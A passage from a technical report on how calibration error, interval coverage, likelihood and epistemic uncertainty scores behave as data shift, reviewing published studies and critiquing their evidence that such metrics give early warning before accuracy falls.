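Wrong forecasts can still produce a flat histogram. Gneiting and colleagues simulate an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which three forecasters take turns at random. One always predicts half a standard deviation too high, another half a standard deviation too low, and the third overstates the variance by 69%. Every forecast is wrong, but the hump in the third forecaster's histogram almost exactly fills the dip in the combined histogram of the other two. Over 10,000 forecasts the overall histogram is essentially flat, and the 90% intervals cover 89.5%. The average NLL reveals the problem,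 at 1.52 against 1.41 for the ideal forecaster in the same simulation, but in deployment nobody knows the ideal forecaster's score.

### Calibration error for classifiers

For a classifier, engineers compare confidence, the probability of the predicted class, with accuracy. They sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

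where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, use this form on whatever delayed labels have arrived. Definitions vary here too, since Bench and colleagues describe ECE as an average of squared differences. Thresholds from one definition don't carry over to the other.

ECE is never negative, so it rises with over-confidence and under-confidence alike. The signed form shows the direction:

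signed gap = mean confidence − accuracy

A positive gap indicates over-confidence and a negative gap under-confidence. Engineers need both the signed gap and ECE, because positive and negative gaps can cancel in the signed average. For example, if half the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.7, the signed gap is zero but ECE is 0.1.

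For yes-or-no outcomes, two further numbers describe the error across the whole range of predicted probabilities. Engineers fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the prediction

The calibration slope b is 1 for a calibrated model. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, or over-confident, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to one half. With a slope of 0.5 and a = 0, outcomes predicted at 90% occur 75% of the time, and those predicted at 10% occur 25% of the time. Engineers usually estimate the calibration intercept a with b fixed at 1. A negative intercept means the predicted probabilities are too high on average, for example because a disease has become rarer.

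The next table shows these metrics for a two-class model that is always 80% confident and predicts both classes equally often.

| Average for the classifier | Accuracy 80% (calibrated) | 70% (over-confident) | 90% (under-confident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.61 | 1.58 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NLL, nats | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
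| Predictive entropy, nats | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As with the heat network, NLL improves when the model is under-confident, and entropy doesn't change. For a classifier, entropy is minus the sum of p ln p over all classes. Lamaakal and colleagues monitor the difference in average entropy between the recent and reference windows.

Some metrics compare entropy directly with the error rate, which can be misleading. Bench and colleagues tested one called uncertainty calibration error on networks that detect atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, from pulse signals. Recalibrating one network lowered its ECE from 0.071 to 0.048 and its NLL from 0.88 to 0.73, but raised its uncertainty calibration error from 0.046 to 0.124. They attribute such conflicts to comparing unlike quantities. In the table above, for example, the calibrated classifier has an entropy of 0.50 and an error rate of 0.20,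 so the metric would indicate a large calibration error where none exists.

With more than two classes, ECE measures calibration only for the predicted class. Resin and colleagues suggest adding two checks that take little computation. One compares the average predicted probability of each class with how often the class occurs. The other uses a confusion matrix, a table of predicted against actual classes, to check that each class is the most common outcome when the model predicts it. They note that this combination still needs testing in practice.

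### How many labels a window needs

Even a calibrated network's 90% intervals won't cover exactly 90% of the outcomes in every window. With n labels in the window, the standard error of coverage is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / n, which is 6 percentage points for 25 labels and 3 for 100.

Suppose engineers want a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a fall in coverage from p₀ to p₁. If hits and misses are independent, the number of labels they need is approximately

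n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The formula gives about 25 labels for a fall from 90% to 73%, though exact binomial probabilities give a figure closer to 30. It gives about 670 for a fall from 90% to 87%, which corresponds to an increase of about 9% in the standard deviation of the errors. With hourly readings, collecting the labels takes about one day in the first case and four weeks in the second.

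Coverage uses labels inefficiently because it records only whether each outcome fell inside the interval. A test of the average squared normalised residual, which carries the same information as NLL minus entropy, would detect the 9% increase with about 430 labels. But the test assumes Gaussian errors and is as sensitive to outliers as NLL.

Strong under-confidence also shows up within about a day. At 90% coverage, the chance of 29 independent hours without a miss is below 5%. If the errors have shrunk to 0.6 MW, the chance is about 84%.

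These counts are lower limits for hourly forecasts because errors in nearby hours tend to be correlated. If four consecutive hours provide about as much information as one independent hour, engineers need four times as many labels. The counts also apply only to a single test, not to one repeated every hour.

### Why small windows inflate calibration error

In small windows, chance makes the accuracy in each bin differ from the confidence. ECE takes the absolute value of each difference, so the usual estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, as *V-ECE* (2026) notes.

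Small samples bias ECE upward. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has confidences all close to 0.8, and 100 labelled predictions are sorted into ten bins of ten. The accuracy in each bin typically differs from 0.8 by about 0.10, so the ECE is about 0.10. With 1,000 labels it would be about 0.03, and with 10,000 about 0.01. The signed gap doesn't have this bias because positive and negative differences cancel. With 100 labels, it is centred on zero with a standard error of 0.04.

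Fewer bins reduce the noise but can hide errors, because over-confident and under-confident predictions in the same bin cancel. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the estimated calibration error can be too high or too low in finite samples, and that the number of bins that minimizes bias grows with the sample size. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derive upper bounds on the bias for bins of equal width and for bins with equal numbers of predictions, and use these bounds to find the best number of bins.

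*V-ECE* avoids the upward bias by splitting the data. It fits a correction to the stated probabilities on one part and measures how much the correction reduces the loss on the other. A poor correction can only lower this estimate, so in small samples it is more likely to miss miscalibration than to indicate it where none exists.

Lamaakal and colleagues subtract the ECE of the reference window from that of the recent window. This removes the bias only if both windows contain a similar number of labels. If the classifier above had 10,000 labels in its reference window and 100 in its recent one, the difference would be about 0.09 even without any shift.

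### Failing subgroups behind a good average

Suppose the heat network's 90% intervals cover 60% of outcomes in the coldest tenth of hours and 93.3% in all other hours. Average coverage is about 90%, but the intervals miss 40% of outcomes when the city most needs heat.

Lawal and colleagues found this pattern in their engineering datasets. They divided the test data into groups by physical variables such as temperature or ship speed and computed the coverage of each group. Under mild shift, the 95% intervals of a deep ensemble (a set of networks trained separately on the same data) covered 91% of true values on average but only 81% in the worst group.

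The worst group's coverage also looks low partly by chance, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. Lawal and colleagues set a low minimum of 15 test points per group. With five independent groups of 15 and a true coverage of 95% in each, there is a 61% chance that at least one group has an observed coverage of 87% or lower. Engineers should therefore compare the worst group's coverage with that of the worst group in reference windows of the same size, rather than with the nominal level.

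The groups must also be defined by something known when the forecast is made. Bench and colleagues instead divided their heart recordings by the true diagnosis. For the network whose overall ECE was 0.071 before recalibration, ECE was 0.023 for recordings without atrial fibrillation and 0.222 for those with it. This difference matters to doctors, but part of it would appear even if the model were calibrated. If a model correctly gives every patient a 30% chance of disease, it predicts "healthy" with a confidence of 0.7. That prediction is right for every healthy patient and wrong for every sick one, so the two groups have calibration errors of 0.3 and 0.7 although the overall error is zero.

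Monitoring by subgroup takes much longer. To detect a fall from 90% to 87% in the coldest tenth of hours alone, the heat company needs about 670 labels from those hours. Collecting them would take roughly nine months even if cold hours were spread evenly over the year.

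## How uncertainty metrics degrade as the data shift

Coverage, calibration error and predictive likelihood all require labels, which can also be used to measure accuracy directly. These metrics therefore give early warning only if they change before accuracy does. Most published experiments compare shifted with unshifted data at a single point, which shows how far each metric moved but not which moved first.

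### When a labelled metric can move first

If a forecaster's predicted standard deviation is fixed, its uncertainty metrics cannot worsen before its errors do. With σ = 1 MW, the heat network's average NLL is 0.92 nats plus half the mean squared error, so the two rise in the same hour. Coverage depends on the same residuals.

With a classifier, NLL can rise further before accuracy falls, because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability. Suppose images gradually become foggier, and the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Accuracy doesn't change, but NLL rises from 0.11 to 0.51 nats.

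This can't happen with concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. A frozen classifier's mean confidence then stays constant, so each point of lost accuracy immediately adds one point to the signed gap between confidence and accuracy.

Some shifts don't affect calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) derives a condition under which a classifier stays calibrated under covariate shift. The condition can hold even when the old and new inputs have different distributions.

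A metric that changes at the same time as accuracy, but by more, can still trigger an earlier alarm because detecting a larger change takes fewer labels. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, detecting a fall in coverage from 90% to 70% takes roughly 20 labels, while detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% takes roughly 420. If both fall together, engineers who monitor coverage learn of the problem sooner than they would from accuracy, but still only after it has begun.

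### Image classifiers under increasing distortion

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is an early large comparison that applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five intensities, to the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As the distortion increased, accuracy fell and ECE rose.

Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant fitted on validation data, gave low expected calibration error (ECE) on lightly distorted images but much higher ECE on heavily distorted ones. Deep ensembles of ten networks worked best under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the gain. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so size alone didn't explain the ensembles' advantage. Later evidence on ensembles is mixed. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025),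 a study of 420 trained models, cites work in which ensembles were not necessarily better calibrated than their members.

Ovadia and colleagues also rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for all methods, but the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, differed clearly between them. The method with the worst accuracy on undistorted digits had the best Brier score under strong shift. Uncertainty metrics therefore show how confident the wrong predictions are, even when they give no advance warning.

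Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, sheared CIFAR-10 images in nine steps until accuracy was almost random. The recalibrated networks' confidence fell as the distortion increased, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy, so expected calibration error (ECE) rose. Fitting the recalibration on artificially perturbed validation images usually helped. For VGG19, it reduced average ECE across the drift tests from 0.158 with ordinary temperature scaling to 0.053. But for the same architecture on ImageNet, ECE rose from 0.045 to 0.093.

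Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same joint decline on satellite and aerial images. They added the same simple classifier to each of 16 image encoders, 15 of them pretrained, and tested them on four datasets with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur.

| Condition | Mean accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84% | About 0.04 on average |
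| Cloud, severity 3 of 5 | 34% | Above 0.2 for 15 of 16 encoders |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 0.32 to 0.82 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 66% | Below 0.2 for 13 of 16 encoders |

Almost every encoder was over-confident, with a positive signed gap that grew with severity. Accuracy also fell most under the corruptions that raised ECE most. The severity levels aren't points in time, but if a satellite's images passed through them in order, these results give no reason to expect that ECE would rise before accuracy fell.

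Good calibration on clean images didn't predict good calibration under shift. The rank correlation between the encoders' expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images and under moderate cloud was 0.07 (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings). Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had about the same ECE on clean images as those pretrained on everyday photographs, but under moderate cloud their ECE averaged 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the everyday-photograph group. The satellite and aerial encoders' internal representations changed less when the images were corrupted, which may have kept their confidence high. This explanation is based on correlations across 15 encoders that also differ in architecture and size.

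Standard corrections did little to improve calibration. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images barely changed the satellite encoders' ECE under moderate cloud, which was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without. Ensembles reduced ECE only partly. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

### Prediction intervals on engineering data

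Lawal and colleagues tested nominal 95% intervals for regression at three degrees of shift. Without shift, the test data came from the same range as the training data. Under mild shift, the test data were concentrated at one end of a physical variable's range or in a rare operating condition, but still overlapped the training data.

On five datasets, hard shift meant that the models had to predict beyond the training range: concrete older than 28 days, buildings with more glazing, a power plant in its hottest hours, and yacht hulls and naval turbines at higher speeds. On the other two, the inputs overlapped with the training data, but their relation to the outcome changed. One covered turbofan engines with a fault absent from training, and the other covered an air-quality sensor in its first winter. The researchers tuned all 12 methods on unshifted data only, as engineers would have to before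 deployment.

| Method | Coverage, no shift | Mild shift | Hard shift | Width under hard shift (target range = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 55% | 0.26 |
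| Boosted quantile trees | 81% | 81% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Quantile neural network | 90% | 85% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| CQR | 96% | 91% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted CQR, answered points only | 96% | 95% | 88% | 0.36 |

Without shift, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage for the 11 methods that always give an interval ranged from 40% to 75%. The kind of shift mattered more than the method. Across these 11 methods, coverage averaged 46% on the five datasets where the shifted data lay beyond the training range and 81% on the other two. Interval quality did not differ systematically between methods in a statistical test, but with seven datasets the test could have detected only a large difference.

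Coverage fell most where errors grew most. Across the 77 combinations of method and dataset, the rank correlation between error growth and lost coverage was 0.74. (The combinations share seven datasets, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.)

Much of the link between larger residuals and lower interval coverage is arithmetic. The typical error grew by a factor of 1.4 on the power-plant data, 2 on the air-quality data, 3.6 on concrete and 14 on naval turbines. With unbiased Gaussian errors, a 95% interval that didn't widen would cover about 84%, 67%, 41% and 11% of outcomes respectively. Lawal and colleagues recommend using residuals to check the intervals, rather than using uncertainty as an early warning of lost accuracy. Once a few labels arrive, larger residuals are an easily computed sign that the intervals have become unreliable.

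The air-quality sensor is the benchmark's only field deployment over time. Training ended on 1 December 2004. On held-out hours from before that date, the four methods tracked monthly covered 93% to 97% of outcomes. From December to March, monthly coverage was 69% to 74% for the Gaussian process, 77% to 84% for the deep ensemble and 86% to 93% for CQR. Coverage dropped when winter began and stayed low, with no sign of a decline in the months before.

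### Why the intervals failed

Lawal and colleagues identify three mechanisms for this degradation. One is that tree-based models predict a constant beyond their last split, so their forecasts and intervals stay fixed even when outcomes change. In the building data, the quantile forest and CQR had learned a heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 25% glazing and predicted the same load at 40%, where the observed average was 25.4. Every tree-based method's intervals covered at most 4% of outcomes on that dataset. Conformal calibration couldn't correct this because it adjusted the intervals by an amount learned where the forecasts were still accurate.

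A Gaussian process widens its intervals away from the training data at a rate that depends on its kernel, the function that sets how strongly nearby outcomes are related. Choosing the kernel by its performance on unshifted data raised the ordinary Gaussian process's coverage from 8% to 48% on the building data, but lowered it from 100% to 80% on naval turbines. More generally, the gains from tuning on unshifted validation data predicted the gains under mild shift but had almost no relation to those under hard shift (rank correlation 0.04).

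Deep ensembles usually gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but the intervals were still too narrow. Multiplying every width by a constant fitted on new labels could therefore restore much of their coverage. Split conformal intervals all have the same width, so rescaling them could not show which predictions are riskier.

Coverage can also be low from the first day, without any shift. In the engine data, each engine supplies many rows. When the training and calibration sets contained rows from the same engines, split conformal coverage on new engines was 90% instead of 96%, and the intervals were narrower. The calibration errors were too small because the model had been trained on those engines. An operator who saw only the low coverage might blame a change in the data.

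### Abstention under weighted conformal prediction

Weighted CQR corrects for covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration points that resemble the new inputs. The weight is

w(x) = density of x among new inputs / density of x among calibration inputs

The new point also receives a weight, and the method treats its unknown score as infinitely large. If that weight exceeds 5% of the total, no finite interval can reach 95% coverage and the method returns an infinite one, which amounts to declining to answer. With equal weights, this happens when there are fewer than 19 calibration points. Unequal weights have a similar effect because they reduce the effective sample size:

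n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Under mild shift, the method abstained on 76% of the yacht data, where n_eff was 7, and on 54% of the building data, where n_eff was 12. It abstained on at most 1% of points in the four datasets with n_eff above 120. On the six datasets where the true weights were known, using them raised average abstention from 26% to 28%, so errors in the estimated weights weren't the cause.

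Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of points on average, and on 98% across the five datasets beyond the training range. Its remaining predictions weren't always reliable. On the concrete dataset, it made predictions for about 3% of points, and its intervals covered only 67% of those outcomes.

A rising abstention rate could alert engineers before any labels arrive, because the method computes the weights from inputs alone. For the same reason, the rate wouldn't respond to the insulation campaign in the heat example.

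### Language models after repeated fine-tuning

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, claim that coverage can collapse before accuracy when developers fine-tune a language model on one task after another. They tested five models, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on seven sequences of classification-style tasks. The main averages exclude an eighth sequence, on writing code. For each task, they set a conformal threshold for 90% coverage, then kept using it as further fine-tuning changed the model. The non-conformity score was the negative log probability of the correct class.

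By the end of the sequences, coverage had fallen by an average of 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by 5.4. In the most extreme case, the coverage of Llama-3 8B fell from 92% to 61% while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Shihab and colleagues report that the ratio of coverage loss to accuracy loss averaged 3.4, but dividing the average losses in their results table gives 3.8, and averaging the individual ratios gives 4.1.

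These ratios compare the sizes of two losses at the end of training, so they don't measure lead time. In the paper's detailed example, Pythia-1.4B learned six language tasks in turn. Mean coverage fell from 90% to 67% after the first task, but mean accuracy stayed within five points of its starting value throughout, so no collapse in accuracy followed the fall in coverage.

The largest fall in that example is also poor evidence. On MNLI, a task with three possible answers, coverage fell from 87% to 34% after the model had trained only on classifying sentiment. The model had not yet trained on MNLI, and its accuracy on the task had started at 30%, about what guessing would give, so accuracy had little room to fall. Two other tasks with large falls, QNLI and RTE, began at 39% and 49% accuracy, and each has two classes, so guessing would give about 50%.

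On the sentiment task, where initial accuracy was 80%, coverage stayed close to 90% except for one drop to 75%, and it recovered after the next task. At the end of the example, mean coverage over the six tasks was 93%, slightly above its starting value. This is hard to reconcile with the average loss of 15 points the paper reports for the same model and task sequence.

Shihab and colleagues explain the coverage loss by changes in the distribution of scores. They measured these with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This distance explained 89% of the variance in coverage change, while the change in accuracy explained only 18%. But coverage at a fixed threshold is itself one point on the cumulative distribution of scores:

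coverage = share of correct-class scores at or below the threshold

The change in coverage therefore can't exceed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, as the paper proves, and a strong relation between them largely follows from how they are defined. The 18% figure is more informative because it shows that accuracy was a poor guide to whether the old threshold still worked.

The paper also derives a bound that separates two sources of lost coverage:

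coverage loss ≤ effect of changing the model + effect of changing the data

The experiment kept each task's test data fixed and changed the model. When a deployed model is frozen, the first term is zero and all the loss comes from the data. The results therefore concern model updates, and they don't show that coverage can be used to warn of data shift in a frozen model.

Ten methods for preserving earlier skills reduced the accuracy loss of Llama-3 8B on a mixed sequence from 8.3 points to between 1.7 and 4.6, but coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer, still fell by 23 to 30 points. A team that checked only accuracy could approve an update that left the model's prediction sets missing the correct answer far too often.

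### Calibration replay

Shihab and colleagues propose to refit the threshold after each update, a procedure they call calibration replay:

1. For each task, set aside 200 labelled examples and never train on them.
2. After each update, compute their scores with the new model.
3. For 90% coverage, use the 181st smallest score as the new threshold for that task.

The usual conformal guarantee then holds again if the stored examples are exchangeable with new ones from the same task. Replay reduced the average coverage loss on the classification tasks from 20.6 points to 1.5. The team also compared replay with other ways of recalibrating Llama-3 8B on the mixed sequence.

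| Threshold or correction | Coverage loss, points |
|---|---|
| Old threshold | 33.1 |
| New threshold from the latest task only | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 |
| One new threshold for all tasks together | 5.6 |
| Calibration replay, 200 examples per task | 1.8 |
| New threshold from 1,000 fresh examples per task | 1.1 |

A shared threshold guarantees coverage only on average over the tasks. More stored examples make each task's threshold more precise. The loss on the mixed sequence fell from 4.8 points with 50 examples per task to 0.6 with 1,000. The paper's general bound is much looser and allows an error of almost 10 points with 200 examples at 95% confidence.

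Replay doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't improve accuracy. (One table gives an accuracy loss of 1.9 points with replay on the mixed sequence and another gives 8, but only the 8-point loss is consistent with unchanged weights.) Replay can restore coverage by making the prediction sets too large to be useful. A model that guesses at random among three classes needs sets averaging 2.7 classes to reach 90% coverage.

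The method requires stored examples that still represent the task. After the insulation campaign, using last year's heat readings would produce the same threshold as last year, so the company would need readings from the insulated buildings.

### When shift makes under-confidence matter

In these studies, shift usually makes models over-confident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that some recent vision models start out under-confident. As image corruption increased, their accuracy fell closer to their low confidence, so their ECE fell too. One of them, ConvNeXt, stayed under-confident even under severe shift.

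Suppose a classifier has 90% accuracy and 80% confidence on familiar images, and 78% accuracy and 76% confidence on corrupted ones. If the gap is the same in every bin, ECE improves from 0.10 to 0.02 while accuracy drops by 12 points. An alarm set to detect rising ECE would not go off. The signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) moves from −0.10 to −0.02, so engineers could detect the change by comparing the gap with its value in the reference window rather than with zero.

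Coverage can also rise under harmful shift. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, the conformal Gaussian process covered every outcome for older concrete, although the typical error across methods was 3.6 times as large as before. In the Pythia-1.4B example, coverage on MNLI reached 100% after the last task, compared with the nominal 90%. A monitor that checks only for low coverage would have missed both cases.

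### Calibration drift with stable ranking

The kidney-injury models mentioned earlier come closer to a natural example of calibration degrading before ranking, because their probabilities drifted while their ranking of patients stayed stable. Guan and colleagues attribute the drift to changes in how common the injury was and in how the inputs related to it.

Part of this pattern arises because researchers usually measure ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher predicted risk than one without it. Label shift changes how common the disease is but not the distribution of inputs among sick patients or among healthy ones, so AUC stays the same.

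Calibration changes when prevalence does. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, used in one where 20% do. If only the prevalence differs, the odds of sepsis for any given patient are 2.25 times what the model predicts, so a predicted risk of 10% should be 20%, and 30% should be 49%. These underestimates harm treatment decisions, and they increase calibration error but don't affect AUC. A rise in calibration error is therefore not evidence that AUC will fall later.

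To tell whether AUC or ECE changes first, engineers need to measure both over the same sequence of time windows. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) tracks both metrics in each window and averages their changes from one window to the next.

The lead can disappear when shift also damages the ranking. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) built five conventional classifiers for chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients in India and tested them on 97 patients in Boston. AUC fell from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58, and the coverage of nominal 90% prediction sets fell from 80–98% to 21–25%.

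One of these classifiers, a logistic regression, gave every Boston patient a set with a single class, and that class was correct for 23.7% of them. Because each set held one class, coverage was the same as accuracy. Exactly 23.7% of the patients had the disease, so calling everyone sick would have given the same coverage. The test is also extreme, since 7 of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston and Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data.

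The clearest early warning appears in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), where researchers repeatedly trained models on synthetic data and ECE began to rise one training round before accuracy fell. When ECE rose by at least 50%, accuracy fell significantly in the next round 91% of the time, and these rises preceded 87% of all significant falls. The paper attributes this to wrong patterns gaining probability before they become the model's top choice, much as in the fog example.

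Here too the model changed rather than the world, so we can't convert the lead of one training round into days of warning for a frozen model. The rule also needs a precise estimate of ECE. If ECE is normally 0.02, a 50% increase is only 0.01, which is as large as the upward bias reported in the previous section for a calibrated classifier with 10,000 labels.

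## Epistemic scores and predictive entropy

When labels are missing, engineers often monitor a model's uncertainty instead of its error rate. Predictive entropy can be computed from a single network, but an epistemic score usually requires comparing several versions of that network.

### How networks produce an epistemic score

The networks in a deep ensemble start from different random weights. Training makes their predictions similar where data are plentiful, but they can diverge elsewhere. Suppose five networks forecast heat demand between 39.8 and 40.2 MW on an ordinary day and between 46 and 54 MW at −18 °C. The wider spread suggests that the networks had too little training data for such cold days. Training an ensemble takes more computation as the number of networks grows.

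Monte Carlo dropout produces varied predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. Engineers leave it on after deployment and pass the same input through the network many times. The score is the spread of the predictions.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights a network passes through during training. Each draw from this distribution is a slightly different network, and engineers compare the draws as they would the members of an ensemble. Variants that need less computation treat only the last layer as random.

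An evidential network needs just one pass. Instead of class probabilities, it outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each of K classes, and these amounts define a distribution over possible class probabilities:

α_k = e_k + 1

S = sum of all α_k

predicted probability of class k = α_k / S

epistemic score = K / S

With two classes and no evidence, the prediction is 50/50 and the epistemic score is 1. With evidence of 49 for each class, the prediction is still 50/50 but the score is 0.02. The word "evidence" is misleading, because the amounts are ordinary network outputs learned on the training data, and nothing in the formulas makes them small for an unfamiliar input.

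### Splitting predictive entropy

For a classifier with several members, the usual epistemic score is a part of the predictive entropy. Let p_mk be the probability that member m gives class k, and let p̄_k be the average over all members. The entropy of the averaged prediction is

H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k ln p̄_k

The p̄_k in front of the logarithm is an average over members, so H(p̄) is the average of one term per member. Each term splits in two:

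−Σ_k p_mk ln p̄_k = −Σ_k p_mk ln p_mk + Σ_k p_mk ln(p_mk / p̄_k)

The first part is the member's own entropy. The second is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average, which is zero if the member's prediction equals the average and positive otherwise. Averaging over members gives

predictive entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

Expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the individual members' predictions, and is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is the average divergence of those predictions from their mean, and is usually interpreted as epistemic uncertainty. It is called mutual information because it also equals how much one would learn about the label, on average, by finding out which member was right.

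| Members' predictions for two classes | Predictive entropy, nats | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 99/1, half 1/99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| All 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Predictive entropy can't distinguish the first two cases, although more data would help only in the second. Both scores are low in the third case, even if all the members are wrong.

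For regression, variance splits in the same way:

total variance = average of σ_m² + variance of μ_m

If the five heat networks forecast 46, 48, 50, 52 and 54 MW at −18 °C, each with a standard deviation of 1 MW, the total variance is 1 + 8 = 9, and the combined standard deviation is 3 MW.

### Testing the scores by withholding data

Nobody can observe the true epistemic uncertainty of a real forecast, so researchers test the scores indirectly. In *Evaluation methodology for disentangled uncertainty quantification on regression models*, Pasini, Arlotti and colleagues removed either 98% or all of the training data for one group of cases and checked whether the epistemic score rose for that group. Their real dataset contained seven years of weekly industrial gas demand in 29 series, which they divided by how variable the demand was.

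In one experiment, 98% of the data for the moderately variable series was withheld. Forecast errors for that group grew, while the aleatoric estimate stayed nearly constant, as it should. The epistemic score rose for deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and random forests, but not for evidential networks.

Across Pasini and colleagues' experiments, ensembles and dropout passed in almost every configuration, while evidential networks failed in almost every one. This failure doesn't show up in ordinary tests. With the full training data, the evidential network's intervals covered 94.4% of outcomes on the real dataset, close to the nominal level and to the other methods' coverage. The researchers can't say whether the method itself or their configuration caused the failure. All four approaches also struggled with the least variable series, even when the training set contained no data from those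 series.

These results partly answer the objection from Kirchhof and colleagues that aleatoric and epistemic estimates are strongly correlated. An epistemic score can rise when training data are missing and still correlate with noise in ordinary use. A rising ensemble score is therefore a reasonable sign of unfamiliar inputs, but not proof. The gas experiment removed whole groups of training data at once, so it provides little evidence about gradual shift.

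### Uncertainty Drift Detection

Baier and colleagues proposed Uncertainty Drift Detection in 2021. The method uses Monte Carlo dropout to compute an uncertainty for each input and passes the values to ADWIN, an algorithm that raises an alarm when the recent average differs from the earlier one. The method needs no labels until ADWIN raises an alarm.

In *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*, Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023) tested whether the choice of uncertainty method matters. They used seven public data streams: gas-sensor readings, electricity prices, images from a time-lapse film under changing weather, and four streams of insect flight patterns with artificial drift. They trained each network on the first 5% of a stream. After every alarm, they retrained it on that 5% plus the most recent 1% of the stream.

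They compared five ways of estimating uncertainty: a plain network, dropout with 100 passes, an ensemble of three networks, SWAG with 100 draws, and activation shaping, which removes 60% of the activations in a late layer. They measured outcomes with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. The table gives simple averages of their results over the seven streams.

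| Source of uncertainty | MCC without retraining | MCC with retraining | Retrainings, all streams | Running time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.28 | 0.42 | 144 | 1.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.29 | 0.42 | 170 | 2.0 |
| Ensemble | 0.28 | 0.42 | 157 | 4.3 |
| SWAG | 0.29 | 0.43 | 167 | 2.5 |
| Activation shaping | 0.28 | 0.42 | 143 | 1.9 |

The plain network did about as well as the methods that need more compute. SWAG was much better calibrated on almost every stream, but this didn't lead to better retraining decisions, probably because ADWIN compares a network's uncertainty with its past values. If a network is always over-confident by the same amount, its average entropy can still change when the data change.

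We can learn little about epistemic scores from this comparison, however, because Winter and colleagues computed the entropy of the final averaged prediction for every method and did not separate out mutual information. In the two-class example above, that entropy is 0.693 nats whether the members agree or contradict each other. The experiment therefore shows that averaging several networks adds little to an entropy monitor, but it does not test whether monitoring their disagreement would work better.

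Most of the improvement in the table may also come from retraining at all, rather than from retraining at the right time. Winter and colleagues also retrained the SWAG networks equally often but at evenly spaced times. Compared with this schedule, the uncertainty alarms did better on three of the seven streams (gas sensors, electricity and one insect stream), clearly worse on two other insect streams, and about the same on the remaining two.

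ADWIN's sensitivity setting ranged from 0.1 on some streams to 10⁻²⁰ on the time-lapse images, where the detector still triggered 43 to 52 retrainings. An engineer would have to choose this value for a new stream without knowing which changes in entropy are harmless.

Winter and Baier both say they target concept drift, but Winter and colleagues define it as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which is data shift in this report's terminology. Their results therefore don't show that entropy can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

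### D3M: a test for deterioration through disagreement

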